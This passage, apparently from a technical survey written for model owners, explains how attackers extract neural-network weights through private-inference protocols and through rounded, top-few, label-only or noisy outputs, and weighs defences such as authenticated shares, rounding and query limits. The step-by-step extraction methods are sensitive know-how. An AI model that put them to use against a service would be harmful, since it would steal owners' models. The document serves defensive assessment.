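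Because the simulator can imitate the protocol's messages, private inference gives a client who follows the protocol no advantage in extraction over an ordinary customer. If an attack worked on the messages from 1,000 private queries, an ordinary customer could run the simulator on 1,000 input-answer pairs, and the same attack would work just as well on the imitations. But the protocol must also deliver the correct answers, so any attack that needs only those answers still works.

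The formal guarantee, which compares the protocol with a trusted third party, allows the client to learn whatever the answer reveals, but summaries of the guarantee can mislead. *SecMoE* (2026), which covers private inference for mixture-of-experts models, requires that a semi-honest client "learn nothing about the server's private input". Taken alone, this would rule out learning anything about that input from the answer.

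Other papers state openly that they do not address extraction. Nocker and colleagues write that model extraction attacks are "out of scope of this work". Wei and colleagues call the client's access to class probabilities "an intended API disclosure, not a breach", and accept that ordinary queries may be enough to replicate any prediction service. These limits are reasonable for a paper on encryption, but they become a problem when an owner takes "the model stays private" to mean that the model cannot be extracted.

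### Five encrypted queries

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) demonstrates the problem using the simple linear model from the first section. A diagnostic laboratory computes a secret score from four encrypted biomarkers, and a hospital decrypts the result. The hospital sent the same five inputs as in the earlier example and recovered the bias and all four weights to within 1.2 × 10^−13. The error came from the encryption scheme's approximate arithmetic on real numbers. Narasimhan concludes that the encryption "does not impede this extraction".

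The hospital followed the protocol throughout, since each probe was a valid encrypted input. A laboratory that could read the hospital's requests might have noticed a patient whose biomarkers were all exactly zero, but an encrypted zero looks like any other encrypted number.

A more complicated model takes more queries to extract, with or without encryption. Narasimhan's software can also evaluate a logistic model under encryption, using a polynomial in place of the exponential. Attacking that model adds only one step, in which the client converts each returned probability back to a score with the formula from the first section.

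### When a client sees more than the answer

Some designs save time by letting the client see internal values. Li and Wang distinguish full-model encryption from schemes that encrypt only the linear layers and have the client compute the other layers on unencrypted values in shuffled order. A simulator given only the input and the answer couldn't imitate those values, so the guarantee described above doesn't apply to these schemes. Li and Wang's attack on shuffled vectors, described in the section on language models, recovered weights up to a reordering of their rows and columns without the client having to break the protocol.

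Another way to save time is to leave part of the model unprotected. Many owners build a small private predictor on top of a public encoder, which turns an image into a list of features. The client can run the encoder itself, encrypt the features and send them to the server, which runs only the predictor under encryption. But the client then knows which part of the model is secret. If the encoder produces 512 features and the predictor is a logistic regression, scores for 513 ordinary images would normally be enough to recover the predictor.

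Wei and colleagues call this a "feature-space shortcut". Their system, Gecko, is designed to limit it by combining features from several levels of the encoder and compressing them with fixed random projections. In their tests, attackers who reused the public parts gained no significant advantage over attackers who trained a surrogate in the usual way. This result covers only the attacks they tried, and it assumes that the client encrypts the true features of a real image. Gecko took between 0.4 and 2.2 seconds per answer.

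A dishonest client can encrypt any numbers, and the server can't tell whether they are a legitimate input. Wei and colleagues exclude such queries from their work. Language models can have the same weakness. The private transformer protocol in *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt* (Liu and Liu, 2023) starts after the step that turns tokens into vectors. If the client performs that step, it can submit vectors that correspond to no text, which removes one of the main obstacles to recovering a transformer's inner layers. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) warns of this in a system where the client supplies a hidden state. It proposes requiring cryptographic proofs about the client's input and stopping the protocol if a proof fails.

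### How a dishonest client changes hidden values

Hybrid protocols give a dishonest client another way to cheat, because the client handles a share of every internal value. In the earlier example, the client held −13 and the server held 10. If the client enters 87 instead of −13, the joint computation gets 97 instead of −3. The client has raised the hidden value by 100 without knowing what it was, and the server can't tell, because its own share hasn't changed.

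*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an attack on many of the leading protocols. The slides for the work, by Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, explain the main step. The client adds enough to every hidden value to make it positive, so the ReLU returns it unchanged, then subtracts the same amount from its share of the result. In the slides' example, the client adds 100 to −3, the ReLU returns 97, and subtracting 100 gives −3 again instead of the correct output, 0. With every ReLU disabled this way, the network is a linear system and the client can solve for its weights.

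The attack needed between 22 and 312 times fewer queries than Carlini and colleagues' 2020 method, which was the best attack through ordinary outputs. It also recovered the weights exactly. The symmetries in the first section do not hide the exact weights of a network whose internal values the client can change. For example, 3·ReLU(2*x* − 4) and 1.5·ReLU(4*x* − 8) both give 18 at *x* = 5. If the client adds 1 inside the ReLU, the first gives 21 and the second 19.5, so the client can tell them apart.

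### Recovering weights from labels alone

Chen and Fan showed that returning only the label doesn't stop this kind of attack. Their client first adjusts the hidden values until two labels tie for first place. It can confirm the tie by adding a tiny amount to each label's final score in turn, which should make that label win. Any change elsewhere in the network will almost certainly break the tie, so the client can use it to detect even small changes.

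To read a hidden value of −3, the client adds increasing amounts to it before the ReLU. Adding 2 gives −1, so the ReLU still returns 0 and the tie holds. Adding 4 gives 1, which breaks the tie. The client narrows the interval between 2 and 4 and finds that the tie breaks at 3, so the hidden value is −3. For a positive value such as 5, the client subtracts an amount before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. The two changes cancel until the amount exceeds 5.

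The client can now attack any layer as if it were the simple linear model. The client adds a large negative shift before the previous ReLU to set all the layer's inputs to zero, so the resulting hidden values are the biases. Setting one input to 1 then adds one weight to each output. The client does not need to recover the earlier layers first, so errors do not build up with depth and several machines can work on different layers at once.

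Chen and Fan tested the method on ResNet-18, an image network with 11.7 million parameters. Extraction took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, and the average relative error of the weights was about 0.004%. The table gives their comparison with earlier attacks.

| Attack | Client's access | Service returns | Deepest network, in layers | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Ordinary | Labels | 1 | 20 to 50 |
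| Jagielski and colleagues | Ordinary | Logits | 2 | About 10 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Ordinary | Logits | 4 | About 200 |
| Lehmkuhl and colleagues | Can shift hidden values | Logits | 10 | 1/*n* for *n* scores |
| Chen and Fan | Can shift hidden values | Labels | No limit | About 50 |

Attacks through ordinary outputs have since worked on networks with up to eight hidden layers, but only very narrow ones. The table also leaves out surrogate models, which can take far less than one query per parameter to build because the attacker doesn't need to recover the weights.

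Private inference is slow, which limits some of these attacks. Extracting ResNet-18 from labels would take about 536 million queries. Liu and Liu cite a fast hybrid protocol that took 15 seconds and 0.11 gigabytes per image with ResNet-32, a different network from the same family. At that rate, the attack would take about 255 years over a single connection and transfer 59 million gigabytes. But extracting a network with 100,000 parameters that returned ten scores would take only about 10,000 queries, or less than two days at the same rate. The owner of a small model therefore can't rely on the protocol's slowness for protection.

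### Making the client prove its shares

The usual remedy is an authentication tag that the client can't forge. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101 and the server picks a secret key, 37. A hidden value of 5 gets the tag 5 × 37 = 185, which is 84 modulo 101. The parties split both the value and the tag into shares. A client that raises the value to 6 must also raise the tag by 37, but it doesn't know the key and has a one in 101 chance of guessing it. Real protocols use much larger numbers. In *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026), the server checks a random combination of all the tags before it releases its share of the answer, so a client caught cheating gets no result from that run.

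Lehmkuhl and colleagues built Muse, the first protocol designed for a server that follows the rules and a client that may not. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) made the ReLU layers much more efficient, and *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) sped up both the linear and the ReLU layers. CRISP replaces the garbled circuits with another way of dividing a computation between two parties.

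| Protocol | Reported by | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Lehmkuhl and colleagues | 1.7 to 2.2 times slower and 1.4 times the communication, after preprocessing | An equivalent semi-honest protocol |
| SIMC | Chandran and colleagues | Up to 11.4 times faster; 23 to 29 times less communication | Muse |
| SIMC 2.0 | Xu and colleagues | 2.3 to 4.3 times faster | SIMC |
| CRISP | Fang and colleagues | 35% less time and 94% less communication on a CIFAR-10 network, after preprocessing | SIMC |

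The figure for Muse leaves out most of its overhead, which comes from preprocessing before the client's input arrives. This stage took about 20 times as much communication as in Delphi, the semi-honest protocol that Muse extends. Xu and colleagues put Muse's total overhead at no less than 15 times Delphi's. Later protocols narrowed the gap, and Chandran and colleagues reported that theirs outperformed the best semi-honest system of the time. An owner who is offered a semi-honest protocol for its speed therefore has reason to ask for a comparison with these newer ones. They are still slow. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CRISP took about 39 seconds and 214 megabytes per image, including preprocessing.

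A proof also covers only the protocol as written. Fang and colleagues found that combining SIMC with reusable garbled circuits, a way to save work across queries, could reveal each ReLU layer's inputs and outputs. They then recovered the weights of a fully connected layer by linear regression, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. CRISP omits one check from an earlier protocol because its designers consider the corresponding attack unrealistic for neural networks. Its proof also relies on extra bits to make forged tags unlikely to pass, while the experiments used 32-bit arithmetic. A buyer should ask whether the reported speeds include those bits.

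Another solution is to remove the client from the intermediate steps. Chen and Fan note that a protocol based entirely on homomorphic encryption or garbled circuits needs only a fixed number of messages, so the client cannot shift hidden values. However, these methods are less efficient.

### What to check in a scheme

An assessor should first check which party the proof assumes may cheat. A semi-honest proof doesn't cover clients who change their shares, and a public service can't assume that all its customers will run the official software unmodified. The word "malicious" or "robust" in a title doesn't mean that the proof covers clients who try to extract the weights. *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, protects the client against a dishonest server. *RobPI* (2026) does consider dishonest clients, but its attack and defence concern clients who manipulate the model's output, not ones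 who extract its weights.

If the owner hires another company to run the model, that company also has to be part of the proof. Sperling and Kulkarni, in *SONNI*, describe a dishonest server that encrypts the model's weights with the client's key and returns them instead of an answer. The owner can't detect this by looking at the encrypted message, and decrypting it to check would reveal the client's result.

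The owner next needs to establish everything the client decrypts, including values the application doesn't display. In Gecko, the client decrypts logits and converts them to probabilities itself, so hiding the probabilities in the application would not keep them from an attacker. Narasimhan describes a search protocol that returns only the best matches but decrypts every candidate's score to rank them. To restrict the output, the owner has to select the label or add noise before decryption. The encrypted answer can also leak information through its random errors unless the protocol hides them.

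Most hybrid protocols reveal the architecture as well. Reagen and colleagues note that the client can learn the number and shape of the layers from its part in the computation. Padding the layers and adding empty ones could obscure this, but their system does neither. Xu and colleagues assume that the client knows the architecture, as do Fang and colleagues. Purely homomorphic schemes reveal less. In one version of Nocker and colleagues' software, the encryption settings reveal the maximum number of successive multiplications and the range of the intermediate values. An owner who relies on a secret architecture to slow weight recovery should therefore assume that a hybrid protocol reveals it.

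The assessor should also check what the server can still count and inspect. The server takes part in every query, so it can limit how many each client makes. But one encrypted message can hold thousands of numbers, and it holds 4,096 with a common setting in Nocker and colleagues' software. If each of those numbers is a separate input, a limit of 100 messages a day would allow 409,600 queries, so the limit has to apply to inputs. Narasimhan also considers splitting the decryption key among several parties, so that the client can't decrypt an answer without their approval. This creates a record of each release, but it doesn't prevent extraction if they approve every request.

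Encryption prevents checks on the content of queries, such as looking for inputs that differ by tiny steps, but accounts, payment details and timing remain visible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests accepting only data that a trusted source has authenticated, which would keep out specially constructed inputs. This could stop attacks on ReLU networks that depend on changing an input by a millionth. It would not protect the laboratory's linear score, because the hospital could extract the parameters from the records of almost any five real patients as well as from its five probes.

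## Choosing how much of the output to return

A model owner who can't reliably tell copiers from customers can still reduce what each answer contains by rounding the scores, returning only the top few, or returning only the label. Each of these also gives honest customers less information. A hospital that receives only "benign" or "malignant", for example, can't send the least certain cases to a specialist first.

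### Rounding probabilities in 2016

When Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding in 2016, Amazon returned probabilities with 16 significant digits and BigML returned them with five decimal places. The researchers rounded the probabilities of multiclass logistic models to between two and five decimals and repeated their attack. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three made the copied models less accurate, but they were still much more accurate than copies made from labels alone.

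The logistic model in the first section shows why so few digits are enough. A score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98201. If the service returns 0.9820, the score must lie between 3.996 and 4.002. If it returns 0.98, the score could be anywhere from 3.66 to 4.18. The attacker can narrow this range by choosing inputs nearer to the boundary between yes and no, where the probability changes fastest with the score. If the service returns 0.50, the score must lie between −0.02 and 0.02.

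Rounding worked better for some decision trees. The attack on them used confidence values to tell end points apart, and rounding can make two of those values the same. On two of the classification trees, the attack kept working until the researchers rounded to two decimals. On the others, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened it. Rounding the confidence did not protect trees that predict a number, because the attack can identify the end point from the number itself. The right number of decimals therefore depends on the kind of model and the attack that applies to it.

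### Rounding that stops the original ReLU attack

In a 2026 student project at MIT, Noman and colleagues studied rounding as a defence against Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack on ReLU networks. The networks they used were tiny. Their service computes each score at full precision, then rounds it to the nearest multiple of *s* = 2^(1−*N*), where *N* is the number of bits. This makes *s* about 5 × 10^−10 for 32 bits and about 0.008 for 8 bits.

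Noman and colleagues ran the original attack on three small architectures, training each from three random starting points. It succeeded in eight of the nine runs with 64 bits and in none with 32. At 32 bits, the average error in the scores was about one part in ten billion. They describe this as below the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, but it is about a million times larger than that noise. Still, hardly any customer would notice an error that small.

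The attack failed because it relies on output changes of about 10^−11 or less, far smaller than the rounding step. Both outputs usually round to the same number, so the slope appears to be zero.

When the weights were rounded to 16 bits and the scores were left unrounded, the original attack still worked almost every time. It broke down only when the weights were rounded to 8 bits. A network with rounded weights is still made of straight pieces with kinks between them, so the attacker can measure its slopes as before and recover the rounded weights, which are the ones the service uses.

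### Why wider steps get around it

The one-input network from the section on exact weights has kinks at −0.5 and 1 and a slope of −1 between them. Suppose the service rounds its output to the nearest 0.01. Inputs of 0.001 and 0.002 give true outputs of −0.501 and −0.502. Both come back as −0.50, so the measured slope is 0. Inputs farther apart, at 0.002 and 0.404, give −0.502 and −0.904, which come back as −0.50 and −0.90. The measured slope is then −0.40/0.402, or about −0.995, close to the true slope of −1.

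Rounding moves each output by at most *s*/2, so the difference between two outputs is off by at most *s*. If the two inputs are 2*R* apart, then

error in the slope ≤ *s* / (2*R*)

The attacker can therefore make up for coarser rounding by using a wider window, as long as the window does not contain a kink. In this example the straight stretch is 1.5 wide, so the error can be as low as 0.0067. If the service rounded to whole numbers, the same window would allow an error of 0.67, which is too large to measure a slope of −1 usefully.

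Noman and colleagues' adapted attack widens the window until the outputs at its ends differ by at least 64 rounding steps, which keeps the relative error below about 1.6%. It also queries the midpoint, and if that output is not close to the average of the outputs at the two ends, the window probably contains a kink and the attack halves it. If the attack can't reach a difference of 64 steps, it uses the widest window it can find, and it discards the point if the outputs at the ends differ by fewer than four steps.

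The attack measures the slope in every input direction at many points along random lines. As in the 2020 attack, a change in slope between neighbouring points gives the ratios of one unit's weights. The attack groups about 200 such changes by direction and takes the median of each group to reduce the error. It then finds the signs by trying combinations and fits the final layer.

Abad and colleagues apply the same principle to networks that return several scores, and they let the window extend further on one side of the point than on the other. They caution that the test for kinks is only a rule of thumb, because a window can pass it and still contain a kink. At low precision, these missed kinks made some of their estimates worse.

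### How far the adapted attack reaches

The table shows how often each attack succeeded. A dash means that Noman and colleagues gave no figure for that setting.

| Bits | Average error in the scores | Original attack | Adapted attack, 20 inputs and 10 hidden units | Adapted attack, 40 inputs and 20 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | About 10^−10 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | – | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
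| 18 | – | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | About 5 × 10^−6 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 | About 10^−3 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The adapted attack counts as successful if the copy's average error is less than half the average size of the original's output, which is a lenient standard. The best copies at 32 bits had an error of about 0.01%, and those at 20 bits stayed under 10%. In tests of the smaller network at 18 bits, the error ranged from 2% to 30%. As fewer bits are returned, an attacker who wants exact weights would therefore have difficulty getting them well before the number of successful attacks falls.

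Rounding also increased the number of queries the attack needed. On a wider network with 3,281 parameters, the adapted attack took 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and 12.2 million at 18 bits. At 16 bits it used 31.5 million and still failed, with an error of 68%. Even at 32 bits, it took about 2,300 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for the 2020 attack on its largest network, where the service returned full-precision scores.

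Noman and colleagues are inconsistent about which setting is safe. Their abstract puts the limit at 18 bits, although the attack succeeded in five of six runs at that setting. Elsewhere they recommend 16 bits, at which it succeeded in one of six. They also call 8 bits safe, but in a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers, the attack failed only at 4 bits. The copy's error was about 12% at both 32 and 16 bits, and 11% at 8 bits. Since the error hardly changed over that range, something other than rounding must have limited the copy's accuracy. This was a single run, but it is enough to show that 8 bits is not a proven threshold.

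The failures at 16 bits may also come from this particular attack rather than from rounding in general. The attack counts the rounding steps between two inputs but does not locate them. In the one-input example, the returned value changes from −0.50 to −0.51 where the true output is −0.505. An attacker can find that input, 0.005, to many decimal places by repeatedly halving an interval. The next change is at 0.015. The true output falls by exactly 0.01 between these two inputs, so the slope is −1 with almost no rounding error. This method needs only two changes on a straight stretch, whereas the published attack aims for 64 steps and gives up below four.

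How well rounding protects a particular network depends on the size of the rounding step relative to the change in the output between neighbouring kinks. The owner can measure this directly, because they can see when each unit switches. That measurement is a better guide than the number of bits that protected someone else's network. Keeping the rounding step secret would not help, because every returned score is a multiple of it.

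### Returning only the top few scores

Returning only the top few scores can still give an attacker the kind of output that the 2020 attack needs. Two precise scores are enough, at least while the same two classes stay on top. As in the attacks on language models, subtracting one log-probability from the other gives the difference between the two logits. In a ReLU network, that difference has the same kinks as a raw score.

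Returning fewer probabilities helps the owner because the attacker learns fewer numbers from each query. Suppose a linear model scores four answers from four input values. Each answer has four weights and a bias, but only the differences between answers affect the probabilities, which leaves 3 × 5 = 15 unknown numbers. A full list of precise probabilities gives three differences per query, so five queries can be enough. The top two probabilities give only one difference per query, so the attacker needs at least 15 queries and must choose inputs that bring different answers to the top.

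For a linear model with *K* classes, returning only two scores instead of all *K* multiplies the minimum number of queries by *K* − 1. The increase is smaller for a ReLU network, because the difference between two scores is enough to find the hidden units and only the last layer has separate weights for each class.

Returning only the top class and its probability hides nothing in a two-class model, since the other probability is one minus the one returned. With more classes, the attacker cannot calculate a logit difference from a single answer. But the interface still returns the label, so any attack that needs only labels still works. Language-model providers also return short lists of scores, and attackers got around that limit by using the logit bias setting.

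### How the boundary between labels reveals weights

A label is an extreme form of rounding. The output of a yes-or-no service changes in only one place, at the boundary between the two answers, but the shape of that boundary depends on the weights. Take a service that computes

*f*(*x*, *y*) = ReLU(*y*) − 2·ReLU(*y* − 3) − 2·ReLU(*x* − 1) − 1

and returns "yes" if the result is zero or more. Where *x* is less than 1, the answer is yes for every *y* from 1 to 5. Beyond *x* = 1 this band narrows, and it ends in a point at (2, 3). An attacker who sees only labels can trace the outline. It bends at (1, 1) and at (1, 5), because one of the units switches on at *x* = 1. The line through these two points is *x* = 1, so the attacker learns that the network contains a unit that computes some multiple of *x* − 1.

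The outline also bends at (2, 3), where the unit with *y* − 3 switches, but one point is not enough to determine a line. The remaining unit switches at *y* = 0, where the answer is no on both sides, so the attacker can't detect the switch from the labels. The attacker doesn't need to, because replacing ReLU(*y*) with *y* would not change any label.

As with the linear model in the first section, the overall scale of the scores can't be determined from labels alone. A copy can therefore make the same decisions as the original but with different confidence.

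Most networks have many more inputs, but the geometry is similar. With 784 inputs, each bend is a flat surface of 782 dimensions where a unit's switching surface crosses the decision boundary. Two bends from the same unit are usually enough to determine its switching surface, which gives the unit's weights and bias up to a common scale factor. To find a bend, the attacker locates two nearby points on the boundary, follows the line through them until it leaves the boundary, and measures which way the boundary faces on each side of the bend. That measurement takes a separate search for each of the 784 inputs.

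Those searches repeatedly halve an interval, so they need inputs with many digits, which ordinary image files do not allow.

### The 2024 attacks

Yi Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind on ReLU networks in 2024. It handled only two-class models, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of units because it had to guess the sign of each one. The largest network they attacked had four hidden units.

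Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, replaced the guessing with a measurement. Starting at a bend caused by one unit, the attacker follows the boundary in both directions and records the distance to the next bend caused by a deeper unit. That distance tends to be shorter on the side where the first unit is active, because an active unit passes changes on to later layers. The tendency is weak in some layers, so the attacker must repeat the measurement at hundreds of bends.

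The researchers report extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden units. Their program calculated the direction of the boundary from the model's own weights rather than through an ordinary label-only interface, and it assumed that it had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. It also skipped sorting bends by unit, which they estimated would take weeks. The experiment shows that the steps work separately on a network of that size, but it does not show what resources a real attack would need.

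### Is the method really polynomial?

An algorithm is polynomial if the work it requires grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that the 2024 attack is not polynomial for deep networks. The attack can recover a unit only if it finds bends where that unit switches. The analysis of the attack assumes that a polynomial number of queries will produce such bends for every unit.

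Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. The probability that a layer's most extreme units switched fell exponentially with depth. They also found that the number of bends a unit produces is roughly proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of inputs on which the unit is active. A unit that is active on 99.9999% of inputs therefore produces about a thousandth as many bends as one that is active on 99.9%.

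An attacker can leave out units that are almost always off with little harm to the attack, but units that are almost always on affect every later layer. When Ito and colleagues left out one such unit in the ninth layer, the weights they recovered in the tenth were slightly wrong. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off.

Depth is still not a reliable defence, because the same paper describes a way around the problem. A ReLU that is almost always on usually returns its input unchanged, so its effect combines with the next layer's weights. The attacker can work out the combined effect from bends in the next layer, which are easier to find. The resulting copy can go wrong only on the rare inputs that switch the unit off. The objection therefore counts strongly against claims of exact recovery in polynomial time, but depth gives an owner little protection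 against a copy that works on nearly every input.

### Sorting the bends and finding the signs

The 2024 attack also had a practical bottleneck, because it had to compare every pair of bends to find which came from the same unit. Each comparison involved about twice as many vectors as the layer had inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) reduces this to four vectors per comparison.

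At each bend, the attacker knows which way the boundary faces on either side. In the toy model, the directions at (1, 1) are (0, 1) and (−2, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0), which is proportional to the weights of the unit that switches there. In a real attack, the lengths of the two vectors are unknown, so the attacker can tell only that the unit's weights lie in the plane containing both. The attacker can test whether two bends come from the same unit by checking whether their planes share a line, since planes from different units normally don't. A faster version of the test roughly estimates the weights at each bend and compares the estimates.

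The faster version took about a minute for 2,000 bends, while Chen and colleagues estimate that the 2024 method would have needed 847 hours. It reduces only the computation, since the attacker still has to find the same bends with the same queries. With labels alone, Chen and colleagues recovered the weights of the first two layers of a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, up to the sign of each unit, and 26 of the 64 units in the third layer. They also extended label-only recovery to convolutional networks with max pooling.

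*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, published by Ito, Miura and Todo in September, removes the need to follow the boundary to find the signs. Its method compares each unit's weights with the directions of the boundary at bends the attacker has already collected, so it usually needs no further queries. In a test on 510 units with 50 bends each, it found 506 signs correctly, compared with 337 for the 2024 method. Both methods had exact information about the bends and the earlier layers, which a real attacker would lack.

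The researchers then carried out the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks without any access to their internals. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit that had a noticeable effect, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random-noise inputs. This figure does not measure agreement on real digits.

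### What withholding scores costs the attacker

The table compares the number of queries with and without scores.

| Target | With scores | With labels only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic models, average | 41 | 2,050 | 50 times |
| Multiclass logistic models, average | About 260 | 26,000 | 100 times |
| Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 164 million | 2.1 billion | 13 times |
| Small fully connected networks, per parameter | 206 | 393,000 | 1,900 times |

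Tramèr and colleagues measured the figures in the first two rows. The copies in the second row agreed with the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs but did not necessarily have the same weights. The LeNet-5 figures are a reasonable comparison because they come from two attacks on the same design. The last row is a much rougher comparison because it uses different networks. Foerster and colleagues report the figure with scores for a network with 1,110 parameters, while the figure for labels comes from the September attack on about 13,500 parameters.

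In the September experiments, the attack needed far more queries for deeper networks. For the network trained on digits, it took 5.3 billion queries with four hidden layers and 106 billion with six, although the deeper network had only about 4% more parameters. The attack used nearly all the queries to collect bends, with each bend taking about 264,000 queries in the deeper network.

At Google's 2016 price of 50 cents per thousand queries, 5.3 billion queries would cost about $2.7 million, far more than a network of that size is likely to be worth. An attacker who had the model in a locked device that answered a million queries per second could make the same number in about an hour and a half. How well returning only labels protects the weights therefore depends on how fast and how cheaply an attacker can send queries.

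Returning only labels is a much weaker defence against surrogates, which need far fewer answers. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 label-only queries to copy small neural networks, and the copies agreed with the originals on 99.2% of test inputs. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested label-only copying of image classifiers against two defences that slightly alter the model's inputs or outputs. Neither stopped the copying, but both left about 99% of the labels unchanged, so the result does not cover defences that change many more labels, which would make the service less accurate for everyone.

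Withholding scores can also interfere with other defences. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that a label-based attack completely evaded MeCo, a defence against model copying. An owner who combines such a defence with a label-only interface should test the two together.

### Which choices block an attack

| Choice | What customers lose | What it does to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five decimals | Almost nothing | No effect on logistic models; four decimals weakened the attack on some decision trees |
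| Two or three decimals | Fine distinctions between scores | Weakens the attack on logistic models; can block the one on some classification trees |
| 32-bit rounding | About one part in ten billion | Defeats only the 2020 implementation |
| 16-bit rounding | About five parts in a million | Raises the price and usually stopped the adapted attack, but a better attack may get through |
| 8-bit rounding | About one part in a thousand | Stopped the adapted attack on networks with one hidden layer, but not in the one test with two |
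| Top few scores | The scores of less likely classes | Raises the price, mainly for linear models with many classes |
| Label only | All information about confidence | Raises the price of weight recovery, often steeply; does not block surrogates |

None of these settings reliably blocks weight recovery from a ReLU network. Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about limiting output precision. An owner whose customers need only a decision should still return only the label, because those customers lose nothing and query limits become far more useful. A network of 24,000 accounts, each sending 100 queries a day, would need about 30 hours to send the three million queries of the 2020 attack and about six years to send 5.3 billion.

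## Choosing random noise and a query limit

Rounding gives the same answer every time a client repeats a query. A provider can instead add a random error to every score, so that a true score of 6 comes back as 6.07 once and 5.91 the next time. Customers get slightly inaccurate scores, and an attacker has to send more queries to find the true ones. How many more depends on the size of the noise, the range of inputs the service accepts and how closely the attacker wants to copy the model. The linear model from the first section shows all three effects.

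### Noise on the linear score

That model has weights of 2, −1, 0.5 and 3 and a bias of 4. Suppose the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that about two thirds of the returned scores are within 0.1 of the true ones. The attacker sends each of the original five probes *n* times and averages the answers. Each average is typically off by 0.1/√*n*. A weight is the difference between two averages, so its typical error is

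0.1 × √(2/*n*)

To bring this down to 0.001, the attacker needs 20,000 repeats of each probe, or 100,000 queries in all, compared with five queries without noise.

Larger inputs make the attack much cheaper. The input (10, 0, 0, 0) has a true score of 24. The attacker subtracts the bias and divides by 10 to get the weight, and the division also makes the noise ten times smaller. Now 200 repeats per probe are enough, a hundredth of the earlier number. In general, for noise of standard deviation σ, inputs of size *R* and a target error of δ,

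*n* = 2σ² / (*R*²δ²)

Limiting the input range matters as much as the noise. Adding noise helps little if the model accepts any number as input, so the owner should reject values outside the range that real customers need.

By the same formula, raising σ from 0.1 to 1 increases the number of repeats per probe a hundredfold, to two million, while the error in a customer's score grows only tenfold. However, an error of 1 in a score of 6 may already make the service useless.

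The attacker can also use fewer queries than the five probes require. If each input can be anything from −1 to 1, the attacker can set all four inputs to −1 or 1 in every query, in balanced combinations. Half the queries then have *x*₁ = 1 and half have *x*₁ = −1. The other inputs cancel out, so the difference between the average scores of the two halves is 2*w*₁. Because every query helps to measure every weight, the total falls to σ²/(*R*²δ²), or 10,000 queries instead of 100,000. An owner who based a query limit on the five-probe attack would set it ten times too high.

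### When the copy is more accurate than the service

Few attackers need weights accurate to three decimals. An attacker who wants to sell a competing score can send varied inputs and fit a linear model by least squares, which chooses the parameters whose scores come closest to the returned ones. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a copy with *p* parameters fitted to *N* queries has a typical error of σ√(*p*/*N*) in its scores on inputs like those in the queries. With five parameters and 500 queries, the typical error is one tenth of σ.

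The copy is then ten times as accurate as the service it came from, and more noise doesn't change this ratio. If σ is 1, the service is typically off by 1 and the copy by 0.1. Noise can therefore hide the exact parameters of a simple model, but it can't stop someone from using the noisy answers to build a copy that is more accurate than the service.

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) analyses how fast a copy improves under different kinds of noise. If the attacker knows the form of the model, as in the linear example, the copy's squared error under independent noise shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. An attacker who knows only that the function is fairly smooth learns more slowly. One such attacker predicts a new score by averaging the answers to the nearest queries. If the model has four input variables, halving this attacker's squared error requires multiplying the number of queries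 by about four without noise and about eight with it.

Wang, Yang and Ding also find that adding the same constant to every answer works better against this attacker than adding independent noise, because averaging can't remove the constant. But in the linear example, a constant of 0.1 only changes the bias from 4 to 4.1, and the attacker can still recover all four weights exactly from five queries. They measure success by the error in the copy's scores, so their result doesn't extend to protecting the weights. Customers also get the same error, so the copy is exactly as good as the service. Noise that drifts slowly from one query to the next is also hard to average out, but most of it cancels when the attacker subtracts two answers received in quick succession.

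### Noise that depends on the input

A provider can stop attackers from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by making the noise depend only on the input. The service combines the input with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator, so it adds the same error each time it receives that input. If it returns 6.07 for (1, 0, 0, 0) once, it returns 6.07 all 20,000 times. The key has to stay secret because an attacker who knew it could compute the noise and subtract it. The key also has to be the same for every account, or an attacker could average the answers that different accounts receive.

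The same idea applies to random rounding. Noman and colleagues discuss a service that returns one of the two nearest levels at random, with probabilities that depend on where the true score lies between them. A score of 0.503 would come back as 0.50 70% of the time and as 0.51 the other 30%. Many such answers average about 0.503, so repeating the query reveals a digit that ordinary rounding would hide.

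Input-dependent noise stops an attacker from gaining anything by repeating a query, but they can still query different inputs, each of which comes with a new error. In the linear example, they can draw all four inputs at random between −1 and 1 and fit a linear model to the answers. With 30,000 answers, this gives each weight to within about 0.001. The best attack on fresh noise needed 10,000 queries, so tying the noise to the input only triples the number of queries needed.

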